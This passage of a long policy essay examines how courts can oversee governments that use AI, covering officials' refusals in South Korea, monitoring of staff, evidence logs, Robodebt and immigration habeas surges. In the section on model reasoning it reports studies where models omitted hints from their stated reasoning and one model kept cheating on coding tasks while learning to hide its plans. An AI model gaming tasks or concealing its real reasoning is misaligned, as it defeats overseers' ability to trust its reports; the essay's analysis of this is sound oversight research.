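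Officials' refusals mattered much more in South Korea. On the night of December 3, 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent soldiers and police to the National Assembly, which could end it by majority vote. Kwak Jong-keun, who commanded the special forces, testified that Yoon phoned and told him to drag the lawmakers out. Yoon denied this. Kwak did not carry out the order, and Cho Sung-hyun, a colonel in another unit, testified that he told reinforcements to wait before reaching the Assembly. A deputy head of the intelligence service said he had ignored an instruction to help arrest politicians. Within about three hours of the declaration, 190 of the 300 members had entered the chamber and voted unanimously to lift martial law.

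Few of these men refused at first. The troops went where Yoon sent them, some broke windows to get in, and police blocked the gates while lawmakers climbed the fences. But they moved slowly, and that was enough because the Assembly needed only a few hours. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it credited resistance by citizens and the passive way soldiers and police had carried out their orders.

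Officials also obstructed a court during the same crisis. In January 2025 investigators came to Yoon's residence with a judge's warrant for his arrest, and his security service kept them out for more than five hours. When they returned twelve days later with far more police, most of the guards stood aside. A trial court sentenced Yoon to five years in January 2026, partly for using the guards to block his arrest, and another sentenced him to life in February for leading an insurrection. His defence minister got thirty years. These sentences give a soldier who gets such an order in future a stronger reason to stall.

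### How often people refuse

South Korea is a dramatic case, and nobody knows how many similar orders officials elsewhere have quietly obeyed. Research on ordinary civil servants suggests that most keep working for leaders they dislike. In *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations* (2023), Jörg Spenkuch, Edoardo Teso and Guo Xu matched US federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations. They found no wave of departures among career staff when the presidency changed parties. Cost overruns were about 8 percent higher on contracts overseen by procurement officers from the party opposing the president's, which the researchers attributed to low morale. Low morale hinders lawful policies as well as illegal ones.

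Surveys and survey experiments can ask officials what they would do with an unlawful order, but people are poor judges of their own courage. In a 1966 experiment by Charles Hofling and colleagues, a stranger who claimed to be a doctor telephoned 22 hospital nurses and told each to give a patient twice the maximum dose of an unfamiliar drug. Hospital rules forbade taking such orders by phone. Twenty-one were about to give the drug when an observer stopped them. When the researchers described the same situation to twelve other nurses, ten said they would have refused.

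A later experiment by Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson (1977) had nearly the opposite result. It used a familiar drug and let nurses talk to their colleagues, and only two of 18 went ahead. Stanley Milgram had found something similar in his obedience experiments, in which an experimenter told people to give a stranger what they believed were electric shocks. Twenty-six of 40 went to the highest voltage when they were alone with the experimenter, but only four of 40 did when two other participants, who were actors, refused to go on.

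None of these people were civil servants handling a court order, and both nursing studies are small. But the findings suggest that refusal depends heavily on whether someone understands what is wrong and sees others object. AI could weaken both conditions without replacing every official. An official who works alone and approves an AI system's recommendations may know little about each case and have no colleague nearby who objects.

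### Less protection for saying no

US law prohibits punishing most federal employees for refusing an order that would require them to break the law. An employee fired for refusing can complain to the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates, and appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board. These protections work slowly, but they give officials a reason to think they might keep or regain their jobs if they refuse.

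In February 2026, the government's personnel office issued a rule that removes much of this protection for a new category of staff, called Schedule Policy/Career. The category is for career officials whose jobs influence policy. The office estimates that it covers about 50,000 people, or about 2 percent of the federal workforce. Agencies can dismiss them without the usual procedures, and they can't appeal to the board. The statute that protects refusals also excludes these jobs. Agencies must set up their own protections instead, so an official who refuses an agency's order has to rely on that agency for protection.

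The administration argues that people who shape policy should answer to the elected president, and the rule forbids dismissing them for their political affiliation. Most front-line staff keep their old status, so the rule probably wouldn't cover the ten agents who went to Mohammed's apartment, but it could apply to senior lawyers and managers who decide how an agency responds to a judge.

*Trump v. Slaughter* matters here mainly because it affects the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from career staff. The board's members had protection from dismissal like that of the trade commissioner in *Slaughter*, and a federal appeals court had already ruled in December 2025 that the president could remove them. Career staff who still have a right of appeal may therefore be appealing to people the president can fire.

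### Watching officials instead of replacing them

A leader can also leave officials in their jobs and use AI to watch them. In April 2025 Reuters reported that Trump appointees had told managers at the US Environmental Protection Agency that Elon Musk's DOGE team was using AI to monitor staff communications for language hostile to Trump or Musk. The report relied on unnamed sources. The agency said it was looking at AI to improve its administration but was not using it with DOGE to make personnel decisions. This evidence is weaker than the sworn testimony about the humanities grants.

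China has tried monitoring on a larger scale. In 2019 the *South China Morning Post* described a system called Zero Trust, which researchers from the Chinese Academy of Sciences had developed with Communist Party agencies. It compared data from more than 150 government and party databases to look for signs of corruption, such as unexplained property or a suspicious contract. In trials that began in 2012 across about thirty counties and cities, it had flagged 8,721 officials. Several local governments had switched it off, partly because officials were uncomfortable with it. The system also couldn't explain why it had flagged someone, so people had to check its results.

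Zero Trust looked for theft, and a court might welcome that. But a similar system could as easily look for disloyalty, such as officials releasing detainees sooner than their superiors wanted. Chinese courts also use software that compares a judge's draft ruling with similar cases and flags the draft if it is unusual. This makes rulings more consistent and lets supervisors see which judges depart from the norm.

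Monitoring can be effective even if it leads to few dismissals. In the earlier example, twenty officials each had a 5 percent chance of refusing an illegal order, and all twenty complied 36 percent of the time. If fear of detection cut each official's chance of refusing to 1 percent, all twenty would comply about 82 percent of the time. The leader would get most of the benefit of an obedient AI workforce without replacing any officials, and would need much simpler AI to do it.

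### Lawful orders that software could carry out

Since 2025, many lawful court orders have also failed because of this same dependence on people. Software could have prevented a good part of the failures on Lawfare's April list. An AI agent that read each new order could have filed the status reports on time and blocked a transfer in ICE's records within minutes. In another of the Minnesota cases, a man was transferred out of the state four hours after a judge ordered that he not be moved. Preventing other failures would still require people, because someone has to unlock the door and find the missing work permit.

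However, ICE would have to want such a system and connect it to the relevant records. The administration assigned 3,000 agents to Minnesota but too few lawyers to answer the petitions. It could likewise use AI to find and arrest more people while compliance with the judges' orders lagged. An AI agent that obeyed court orders might also have refused to schedule Mohammed's arrest, but Liggins could still have told ten people to go to his door.

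Officials rarely refuse unlawful orders, though one who stalls at the right moment can make a big difference, as Kwak did. They fail to carry out lawful court orders much more often, usually for more mundane reasons. An agency could therefore let software file reports, block transfers and process releases as soon as a judge orders them, but require several people to approve an arrest or a deportation. This arrangement would sometimes free someone whom a higher court would have kept in detention. But overworked staff could no longer keep people locked up by missing a deadline, and a leader who wanted to deport someone illegally would still need officials to agree.

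## What a judge can find out about the government's conduct

When ICE kept someone past a court's deadline, the judge could see that the deadline had been missed but usually couldn't tell whether the cause was overload or defiance. Without knowing the cause, a judge may hold an office in contempt when it only needed more time, or give more time to an official who is defying the order.

In *Negotiating the Federal Government's Compliance with Court Orders*, Parrillo (2019) concluded that when a federal agency falls short of a court order, the judge's central problem is learning why and whether the agency could do more. He studied disputes in which someone sought a contempt finding against a federal agency but the judge never made one. His research assistants searched about 1,400 court dockets from roughly 1990 to 2015 for disputes in which the judge or the agency took the threat seriously,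 and he read filings from about 200 of those disputes. He calls the study an initial exploration because filings don't capture what lawyers settle in private.

### Splitting the difference

An agency that has failed to act often has no administrative record, so judges rely on progress reports and officials' sworn statements. Usually nobody cross-examines those officials.

In one of Parrillo's cases, a judge told the Fish and Wildlife Service to reconsider its refusal to protect the habitat of five rare plants. The agency asked for 28 months in all, the environmental group that had sued proposed 6, and the judge allowed 17, the midpoint. A week before the deadline, the agency asked for eight more months. When the group sought a contempt finding, the agency finished in three. An assistant director swore that staff had worked overtime and put off other court-ordered tasks. That may well have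 been true, but the judge had no way to know whether 17 months had been reasonable.

Former officials sometimes provide better information. In the 1980s the Environmental Protection Agency said it needed four years to write some air pollution rules. David Hawkins, who had supervised that work under the previous president, swore that his staff had written equally complicated rules much faster, and the judge allowed two years. Parrillo found no other case like it.

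A judge who knows too little can also be too harsh. Donald Molloy, a Montana judge, gave the Forest Service 18 months to study its use of fire retardant and said he hoped it wouldn't ask for more time at 17 months and 29 days. It asked on exactly that day. Molloy suspected political resistance and asked for arguments on whether to jail an undersecretary of agriculture. The undersecretary and five career officials then spent two afternoons explaining that two agencies had misunderstood how many species they had to check. Molloy seemed to accept that bungling had caused the delay.

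If AI agents had done this work, Molloy could have asked for a time-stamped list of every species file and seen where the work had stalled. An agency would also find it harder to blame a staff shortage if it could run more copies of a model. But judges often compare an agency's pace with its past pace, and an agency that has just switched to AI has no comparable record. A list of stalled files also wouldn't show that someone had told the supplier to do court-ordered work last.

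### The benefit of the doubt

Under the presumption of regularity, judges start by trusting officials' stated reasons, which resolves many of these gaps in the government's favour. The Supreme Court showed the presumption's limits in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). Wilbur Ross, the commerce secretary, had said he was adding a citizenship question to the census because the Justice Department needed the data to enforce voting rights. Emails and testimony showed that Ross had wanted the question long before the department asked, and that his staff had looked for an agency to make the request. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that judges need not show "a naiveté from which ordinary citizens are free" (quoted in Just Security).

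The ruling is fairly narrow. The Court accepted that officials can have unstated motives, but objected because the stated reason appeared contrived. The evidence emerged only because a trial judge had let the challengers look beyond the agency's record, and the Supreme Court had still stopped them from questioning Ross. If his staff had asked a language model for a legal justification instead of approaching another department, the emails that revealed this might not exist. The prompt would have been just as damaging if someone had kept it and the challengers had known to ask for it.

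Just Security counts 90 cases since January 2025 in which judges expressed distrust of what the government told them, and at least 150 more in petitions from detained immigrants. "High deference is out; trust, but verify is in," wrote Zia Faruqui, a magistrate judge in Washington. The judges' complaints range from suspected lies to careless affidavits. The count doesn't mean that the presumption has gone. A trial court decision on FindLaw notes that judges in its district have generally required "clear evidence" that an agency's record is incomplete. Challengers may therefore need to know roughly what is missing before a judge lets them look for it.

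### Officials on the witness stand

A judge can learn more by questioning an official in person. Parrillo calls this a "quasi sanction", because a busy official has to prepare for hours and risks public embarrassment. Staff also work harder to keep their boss out of court. But appeals courts protect agency heads from having to appear. When a Florida judge ordered the head of the Environmental Protection Agency to explain years of delay in protecting the Everglades, an appeals court ruled that her deputy for water knew more and could go instead. Parrillo found no case in which an appeals court had refused a government request to excuse an agency head.

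AI could undermine the reasoning behind this protection. If an AI system did the work, there may be no deputy who knows more than the agency head. Judges would then have to call the head, call an engineer who knows the software but not the policy, or accept documents alone.

Just Security's *Confrontation in Court* (2026) argues that orders to testify have worked unusually well against the Trump administration. Judge Schiltz's order to Todd Lyons, the acting head of ICE, got Juan T.R. released within hours, though Schiltz never learned why ICE had held him. Such an order would still work if software had missed the release date, as long as the agency was headed by a human who wanted to avoid appearing in court.

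Charles Ezell, the acting head of the government's personnel office, had sworn that his office never ordered the mass dismissal of recently hired federal employees. In March 2025, Judge William Alsup ordered him to testify about this. The government withdrew the sworn statement and argued that this made his testimony unnecessary, according to Bloomberg Government's *OPM Chief Won’t Testify in Mass Federal Layoffs Challenge*. At the hearing, its lawyer offered press releases in which agency leaders said they had made the decisions themselves. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *American Federation of Government Employees v. United States Office of Personnel Management* (2025) records Alsup's reply that the government was hiding its witnesses because "cross-examination would reveal the truth". He ordered agencies to rehire dismissed employees, but the Supreme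 Court suspended that order in April on the ground that the groups that obtained it lacked the right to sue.

Suppose one AI system had sent all the dismissal letters. If it had logged an instruction from the personnel office, Alsup could have answered his question quickly by reading the log. Without the log, the plaintiffs would have had a harder time than they did, because far fewer managers would have remembered being told what to do.

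Gregory Bovino, a Border Patrol commander, testified in a case about force against protesters and journalists in Chicago. He had claimed that he threw tear gas into a crowd after a rock hit him. Faced with video, he admitted that nothing had hit him until after he threw the gas. An appeals court blocked Judge Sara Ellis's order that he report to her every weekday, but he still had to answer the plaintiffs' questions over three days. In *Chicago Headline Club v. Noem*, Ellis (2025) compares agents' written reports with their body camera footage. One agent described a crowd as "becoming increasingly hostile" when the footage showed people standing at least thirty feet away.

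At least one agent used ChatGPT to write such a report, which Ellis discovered because his own camera had recorded him doing it. Fortune (2025) describes a footnote in which Ellis said the agent gave the program a brief sentence and asked it for a narrative. She thought this "may explain the inaccuracy of these reports". ChatGPT had no information about what happened in the street except what the agent supplied, so it could only elaborate on that.

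### The lawyer who had been in the room

Erez Reuveni, the Justice Department lawyer who lost his job after admitting a wrongful deportation in court, filed a whistleblower complaint in June 2025 about a hearing on March 15. Judge Boasberg had asked at the hearing whether any deportation flights would leave in the next day or two, and Drew Ensign, a government lawyer, said he didn't know. Two planes took off while the court was in recess. Reuveni alleges that Ensign had attended a meeting the day before the hearing where Emil Bove said planes would leave that weekend. The department disputes Reuveni's account, but Senate Democrats published texts and emails that support parts of it.

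An AI system that drafted the government's filings might have access to every email about the flights, and so have more information than Reuveni had. But the judge would get only the information that people chose to pass on. A lawyer who signs a filing has a duty not to mislead the court, yet he can honestly sign a false one if nobody has told him the truth. A government that used AI to coordinate an operation could easily keep its courtroom lawyers ignorant. *Confrontation in Court* already describes lawyers in Minnesota who couldn't explain what ICE had done.

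AI could reduce leaks in a similar way. In January 2026 the Associated Press published an ICE memo telling officers that they could force their way into some homes without a judge's warrant. Whistleblowers had given the memo to Congress. ICE had restricted who could read it, but officers have to be taught a policy before they can follow it, and any trainer or officer might object. The same instruction to an AI system might be one line in a settings file that only a few engineers ever see.

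### Secret systems and trusted ones

The hardest case for a court is an AI system that is both secret and inscrutable. Ashley Deeks's book *The Double Black Box* (2025) is about such systems. US courts deferred to the government's claims of secrecy long before AI. After an Air Force bomber crashed in 1948, three widows sued and asked for the accident report. The Air Force said the report contained military secrets, and in 1953 the Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold it without any judge reading it. The report became public decades later. It described maintenance failures and contained little that looked secret.

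A judge who had read that report would have understood it, but one who gained access to a secret targeting or surveillance model might find billions of numbers and no explanation of why the model had selected a particular person. Experts with security clearance could help, but most of them would work for the government or its suppliers. Deeks puts more hope in Congress than in judges.

Courts can also fail to examine software that is neither secret nor especially complicated. In 1999 Britain's state-owned Post Office began installing an accounting system called Horizon, which sometimes showed money missing from branches that had lost none. Courts convicted more than 900 people who ran or worked in branches, about 700 of them in prosecutions that the Post Office brought itself. Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer was working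 properly. Parliament abolished that rule, and courts went back to presuming that a computer was reliable unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't.

Branch managers had no such evidence, because Fujitsu and the Post Office held it. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, asked repeatedly for more Horizon data before a court jailed her in 2010, while she was pregnant. The truth came out partly because Richard Roll, who had worked for Fujitsu, told the BBC and later the High Court that its engineers could change branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office had denied. In 2019 the High Court found that the early version of Horizon was "not remotely robust". The 555 claimants settled for £57.75 million, most of which went on the cost of the case.

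The presumption and the Post Office's failure to disclose what it knew both contributed to the scandal, and the presumption let the Post Office benefit from that failure. The presumption of regularity could likewise let a government benefit from withholding what it knows about its AI, if judges apply it to software as well as officials. They have little reason to, because a judge may trust an official who has sworn an oath, has a career to lose and can be punished for perjury, and none of this applies to a model.

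### What the spreadsheet contained

The humanities grants case shows how much a court can learn about the government's use of AI when the records survive. The government first gave Judge McMahon 27 documents as its complete administrative record. She blocked the grant cancellations in July 2025 without knowing in detail how DOGE had used ChatGPT. McMahon (2025), in *The Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, found that the record was "far from complete" and that the government had not searched in good faith. In January 2026 the government produced about 3,700 more documents but withheld 96. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities* reports that she rejected every ground the government gave for withholding them. In July the government appealed her final judgment.

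The new documents included a spreadsheet with the prompt that a DOGE employee, Justin Fox, had used more than a thousand times. In it, Fox asked whether each grant related "at all" to DEI, which he had not defined, and told ChatGPT to answer yes or no, with an explanation, in under 120 characters. ChatGPT returned "yes" for a history of how the plastics industry changed city building codes. The explanation summarized the project without connecting it to diversity and ended with the hashtag "#DEI".

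A human screener would not have left such precise evidence. If Fox had sorted the grants by hand, the scholars' lawyers would have had to ask him months later about his reasons for each one. Instead, McMahon could read the test Fox had applied to every project and see that it was absurdly broad.

Without testimony, the documents would still have misled the judge. Fox wrote to the agency's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, that he was "getting pressure from the top". His colleague Nate Cavanaugh testified that no such pressure had come from the White House and that the message was a tactic to hurry McDonald. The cancellation letters carried McDonald's name, but he testified that he hadn't typed it and hadn't known ChatGPT was used. ACLS, one of the groups that sued, has published transcripts of all three men's testimony. An AI system's log might also contain a false message like Fox's, and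 a judge would need someone to question about it.

In February 2020 a Dutch court ruled against the government over a fraud-detection system even though the government had refused to reveal the system's risk model. The system, SyRI, combined data from many government databases to flag people for possible benefit or tax fraud, mostly in poor neighbourhoods. The government argued that fraudsters would adapt if it disclosed the model. The district court in The Hague held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, because nobody could check how the system worked or whether it discriminated. The government didn't appeal.

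The Dutch judges held the secrecy against the government, unlike the English courts, where it had hurt the defendants. But SyRI was a publicly known system that civil rights groups could challenge, and the European Convention on Human Rights required the state to justify it. The closest equivalent in the United States is a due process argument. In 2017, a federal judge relied on due process to let Houston teachers challenge job ratings from a secret algorithm that they couldn't check, and the school district then settled.

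### When a log is good evidence

A log helps a court only if the agency kept it, kept all of it, hands it over and couldn't have secretly changed it. US law deals with each of these conditions, but mostly through rules written for paper and email.

| Condition | What US law requires | Where it is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | Agencies must preserve records of their decisions in any format, and save relevant files when they expect a lawsuit | The statute doesn't name prompts or model versions |
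| Complete | The court must review the "whole record" | The agency assembles the record itself |
| Disclosed | Judges can order an agency to hand over what it left out | Privileges cover internal advice and state secrets |
| Hard to alter | Falsifying records to obstruct an investigation or case is a crime | The Justice Department prosecutes it, and no general rule requires tamper-evident logs |

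Fox's prompt survived because it was in a spreadsheet. If he had typed his questions into a phone and acted on the answers, the scholars might never have seen them. Officials can already send messages that delete themselves, and *American Oversight v. Hegseth*, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, is a suit over cabinet members' use of such messages on the app Signal. When an agency destroys records, the Federal Records Act leaves it to the agency's head and the national archivist to ask the attorney general to recover them, and all three work for the president.

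A complete log would include the version of the model, the documents it read, its answer, any changes a person made, and the standing instructions the agency gave it before each case. The standing instructions matter most if someone has told the system to be harsh. Caputo's proposed dossier would put much of this in the administrative record by default, whereas challengers now have to ask for it. In *Order on Motion to Complete the Administrative Record*, a ruling in a suit over cancelled health research grants, Young (2025) allowed a request about "AI Use". He refused, for the time being, a request for metadata, which shows who created or edited a file and when. Challengers would need metadata to find out whether anyone had changed a log.

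Engineers know how to make later changes to a log detectable. A program computes a short code, called a hash, from each log entry together with the hash of the entry before it. Every night the agency sends the latest hash to someone outside the executive branch, such as the court. If an official later edits an entry from March, the hashes from that entry onward change and no longer match the ones the court holds. An entry is protected only once the agency has sent a hash that covers it. The method can't show that an entry was true when the system wrote it, or that officials weren't using a second system with no log.

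The EU's AI Act is more specific. It will require high-risk AI systems to record events automatically, and bodies using those systems must then keep the logs for at least six months. These duties don't apply yet, and the Act exempts systems that governments use only for national security. Six months is also less than the roughly nine months that the humanities scholars waited for the main documents in their case.

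### Whether a model's reasons are its real ones

US law requires agencies to give their genuine reasons. A log may contain the model's explanation of its decision, but no general rule establishes whether that explanation meets the requirement. The evidence suggests that a court shouldn't assume the explanation is accurate.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, tested models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The researchers gave them multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 39 percent. Explanations that left the hint out tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a detailed explanation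 isn't necessarily truthful. The experiment shows that a model can give a fluent explanation that omits what changed its answer. The percentages may not carry over to an agency's system, because newer models have replaced both of these and exam questions aren't government decisions.

Training can make this worse. In another 2025 study, OpenAI researchers penalized a model whenever its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on programming tasks. The model kept cheating but learned to hide its plans. An agency that trained its system to give reasons judges would accept might get the same result without intending to deceive anyone.

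The humanities ruling adds evidence about ChatGPT's explanations from real government work. McDonald testified that some of them made no sense. McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had supplied whatever Fox seemed to want. That is plausible, though she cited no test of it. Fox had asked ChatGPT to answer yes or no and then explain, so the explanations may have been justifications for answers it had already given.

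Officials also give false reasons, as Ross did, but a court could check a model's reasons by rerunning the case with one fact changed, as Caputo proposes. Suppose an agency's system refuses a protest permit and cites a missing insurance certificate, but the applicants suspect the real reason was their group's name. Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so an expert runs each version of the application 200 times. The system refuses the original 180 times, the version with the certificate added 176 times, and the version with the certificate still missing but the group's name removed 30 times. In this invented example, the name affected the decision far more than the certificate did.

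Such a test would be much stronger evidence than the model's own explanation. But the expert would also need the system's standing instructions and the version of the model that refused the permit. Companies regularly retire old models, and once the supplier has deleted that version, nobody can run the test.

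## Whether courts can act in time

A judge with complete logs and honest witnesses can still rule too late, as happened for some of the scholars in the humanities grants case. A government that uses AI can act faster and on more people at once, so it matters how early a judge can step in and how many people one order protects.

### Orders before the final judgment

A full lawsuit takes months or years, so courts rely on temporary orders in the meantime. Before issuing a preliminary injunction, a US judge considers whether the plaintiff is likely to win, whether waiting would cause irreparable harm, which side a mistaken ruling would hurt more, and the public interest. Irreparable harm is roughly harm that money can't compensate for later. Lost wages usually don't count, but missing the chance to vote in an election does. The judge has to predict the outcome from limited evidence, and some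 of these predictions are wrong.

Courts have often had time to block a policy because agencies needed time to carry it out. On January 20, 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to stop recognizing the citizenship of some children born in the United States, including those whose parents were there illegally. He gave the agencies 30 days to prepare, and three federal courts blocked the order within that time. An agency whose AI system could apply a new policy as soon as someone edited the system's instructions might not need those 30 days. Courts would then lose that time to act before the policy took effect, unless a statute required a waiting period.

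### What *Trump v. CASA* changed

All three courts had issued universal injunctions, which stop the government from applying a policy to anyone, including people who never sued. Presidents of both parties had complained about such orders. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. CASA, Inc. and Nationwide Injunctions During the Second Trump Administration* reports 86 cases with such injunctions from Trump's first term and 28 from Joe Biden's.

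The government asked the Supreme Court for narrower injunctions and got them in *Trump v. CASA, Inc.*, decided six to three on June 27, 2025. The majority held that Congress had probably never given federal courts the power to issue universal injunctions. A judge may give each plaintiff "complete relief" but no more. If a pregnant woman sues over the citizenship order, an injunction that protects her own child gives her complete relief, and extending it to other families would not make her relief more complete. The Court did not decide whether the citizenship order was lawful.

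Dissenting in *Trump v. CASA*, Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned that until every affected person sued and won, "the Government may act lawlessly indefinitely" (reprinted by Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog). The ruling's immediate effect was smaller than she warned. The Congressional Research Service's *Nationwide Injunctions and Universal Judicial Relief One Year After Trump v. CASA* identifies 34 cases with nationwide injunctions in the five months before the ruling, and according to Legis1, 14 of those injunctions were still in effect a year after it.

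*CASA* also left several other ways to protect people who haven't sued.

| Route | Whom it protects | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Class action | Everyone in a defined group | The members must share a legal question, and some statutes bar class-wide injunctions |
| Setting a rule aside | Everyone the rule covers | It may not reach orders the president issues directly |
| Relief that can't be divided | Anyone who happens to benefit | The government may show that a narrower order would work |
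| Suit by a state or association | Its residents or members | It must have a right to sue |

In a class action, a few people sue on behalf of a group. A judge first has to certify that the group is large, that its members share legal or factual questions, and that the people suing represent the rest fairly. Certification can be slow, but *In CASA You Missed It* (Sohoni, 2026) notes that four justices expected courts to protect a proposed class before certifying it, and the majority didn't dispute this. A New Hampshire judge blocked the citizenship order for a nationwide class within two weeks of the *CASA* decision.

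The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how US agencies make decisions, requires courts to "set aside" unlawful agency action. Courts have long understood this to mean that a rule they set aside no longer applies to anyone. About half of the 152 lawsuits over Trump's actions covered in Bloomberg Government's *Top Court’s Injunctions Ruling Moves Focus to Administrative Law* relied on this statute. But Arnold & Porter's *Challenging Federal Government Actions After Trump v. CASA* (2025) notes that a presidential order that takes effect without an agency rule arguably falls outside the statute. Courts may also lose the power to set rules aside for everyone, because in October 2026 the administration asked the Supreme Court to decide whether they have it (Supreme Court Report's *Department of Health and Human Services v. Texas Medical Association*).

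Sometimes a court can't help the plaintiff without helping others. In the *CASA* majority's example, ordering a neighbour to turn off loud music benefits the whole street. Sohoni puts the census citizenship question in this category, since the form either includes it or doesn't. States can make a similar argument. When a group of states challenged the birthright citizenship order, an appeals court upheld a nationwide block because families move across state lines.

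### Three years of Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how long an unlawful automated policy can last when people challenge it one at a time. Welfare payments there depend on what a person earned in each fortnight. The scheme took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it by 26, and treated the result as their income for every fortnight.

Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other half. Averaging the A$13,000 total over the whole year gives an income of A$500 a fortnight, including the fortnights on benefits. The student truthfully reported no income for those fortnights, but will get a demand for repayment unless they can find the old payslips.

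The government started using averaging this way in 2015 and automated the process from July 2016. Officials had been checking about 20,000 cases a year, and the new system could start that many in a week.

In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, decided that an averaged figure did not prove a debt, and he reached the same conclusion in four more cases. But the tribunal didn't publish its first-tier decisions, and they bound only the parties to each case. The government accepted each loss rather than appeal to the tier that published its decisions, and it kept sending notices to everyone else. Parrillo calls this practice nonacquiescence. The government didn't renew Carney's appointment when it ended later that year.

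Legal aid lawyers then went to the Federal Court. In their first case, the government cancelled the woman's debt before the judge could rule on it. In the second, they represented Deanna Amato, who had already lost a tax refund of about A$1,700. On November 19, 2019, the government announced that it would stop relying on averaging alone. Eight days later, with the government's consent, the court declared Amato's debt invalid. The automated scheme had run for more than three years, including 32 months after Carney's first decision.

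The Federal Court later said the government had claimed at least A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts from about 433,000 people and collected A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. A royal commission reported in 2023 that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging would probably require new legislation.

Robodebt's calculations required only division. The government kept the scheme going by keeping its losses in small cases quiet, and never defied a court order to do so. A more capable system could raise debts for subtler reasons, which would make an error shared by many debts harder for a claimant or a tribunal to spot.

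Some failures may never become public enough for anyone to sue. In *The Chancellor Trap*, Niu (2026) compared countries between 2016 and 2024 and found fewer publicly recorded AI failures in states with more capable and more digitized administrations, after allowing for the growth of AI there. Niu suggests that such governments absorb errors internally before outsiders notice. They may also make fewer errors, and the two explanations are hard to tell apart in the data. Robodebt doesn't support Niu's explanation very well, because newspapers covered the scheme within months and it still ran for almost three more years.

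### One legal question, 100,000 petitions

In July 2025 the US government began denying bond hearings to almost everyone it detained for being in the country illegally. Earlier administrations had denied them mainly to people who had recently crossed the border. One detainee was Ricardo Aparecido Barbosa da Cunha, a Brazilian who had arrived in 2005 and held a work permit, according to Roll Call's *Trump’s immigration detention policy to face justices* (2026).

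Judges rejected the policy almost unanimously at first. By mid-November 2025, the government had lost 282 of 288 cases over it (Karp, 2026, *Habeas Cases Flood Courts After Immigrant Detention Shift*). But each victory got a bond hearing or release for only one person, so the next detainee had to file a new petition.

Detained immigrants filed fewer than 500 habeas petitions in 2024. On February 2, 2026, federal courts had 13,184 active cases, and Talbot and colleagues show that filings peaked that month. By December 1, the number filed since January 2025 was above 100,000. Bloomberg Government's *Immigration Detention Cases Weigh on Courts, Months After Spike* (2026) gives figures for some of the worst-hit courts.

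| Federal court | Before | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Eastern California | 1 petition in all of 2022 | Nearly 3,900 by the end of May |
| Middle Florida | 152 in 2025 | About 2,000 by May 15 |
| Minnesota | 12 in 2024 | More than 1,200 by mid-June |

Courts gave these petitions priority, which delayed other lawsuits. Judge Schiltz in Minnesota said that civil rights, business and contract cases had "suffered the brunt" of the delays. The Middle District of Florida got approval to hire three more staff attorneys, and the chief judge in San Diego wanted two more law clerks. Adding judges is harder. Congress passed a bill in 2024 that would have given the Eastern District of California four more, but Biden vetoed it. Randy Crane, a chief judge in Texas, said that when he told Chief Justice Roberts about the overwhelming number of petitions, Roberts "just sort of smiled."

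Immigration attorneys told Karp in February that courts were resolving petitions surprisingly fast and that US attorneys' offices were having the most trouble keeping up. One of them, Marc Prokosch, pointed out that Congress had funded ICE's operations but not lawyers to defend them. No national count shows how many government lawyers worked on the petitions, but half the civil division in Minneapolis had already left. Overload explains many of ICE's violations of court orders.

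How long a detainee waited depended heavily on the court. Astudillo found that judges in parts of Mississippi and Louisiana usually took three months or more, while those in Minnesota often took less than two weeks. Some detainees asked to be deported rather than keep waiting, so the delay determined the outcome for them regardless of the law.

Even before *CASA*, a statute barred lower courts from issuing class-wide injunctions against much of immigration detention law. Dan Gividen, a Texas immigration lawyer, therefore overstated the decision's effect when he told Karp that it "is the reason" for so many separate cases. In November 2025 Judge Sunshine Sykes in California instead certified a nationwide class, declared that its members were entitled to bond hearings, and annulled the government's guidance. Her ruling was easier to ignore because it wasn't an injunction, and two months later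 she wrote that immigration judges, who work for the Justice Department, still seemed to be using the interpretation she had rejected.

On October 1, 2026, about fifteen months after the policy began, the Supreme Court agreed to review it. Nine appeals courts had ruled against the policy and two for it, so the government could still win. Whichever side wins, the Court will decide in one ruling a question that trial judges have had to decide thousands of times.

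### How many judges it would take

AI could quickly overwhelm courts that hear each person's case separately, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a government system makes 100,000 decisions a day and 2 percent of them, or 2,000, are unlawful. If people challenge 5 percent of the unlawful decisions, courts get 100 new cases a day. At three hours of a judge's time each, these cases fill the working day of about 38 judges. The other 1,900 unlawful decisions each day stand, which adds up to 475,000 over 250 working days, more than the number of people Robodebt affected in total.

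If AI legal help raised the share of challenges to 50 percent, the courts would get 1,000 cases a day and need about 375 judges. The United States has 677 authorized district judgeships, and those judges also hear every other federal case.

These figures leave out challenges to lawful decisions, which people would also bring because they often can't tell whether a decision was lawful. If only 1 percent of the 98,000 lawful decisions led to a lawsuit, courts would receive another 980 cases a day and need about 368 more judges. The total of about 743 judges is more than they have, even though 98 percent of the government's decisions were lawful.

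AI could also save judges time. If it cut each case from three hours to thirty minutes, the 1,000 challenges would need only about 63 judges. A cut that large is plausible for repetitive paperwork cases, but not for cases that depend on whether a witness is telling the truth.

The detention surge suggests that courts struggle well before their judges' total time is used up. If each of the roughly 100,000 petitions took three hours (a guess), they would have occupied about 79 judges full-time since January 2025, or 12 percent of the total. But the petitions arrived mostly within one year and in a few districts, and a judge in Vermont can't easily take on a thousand cases from Sacramento.

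### One order for one system

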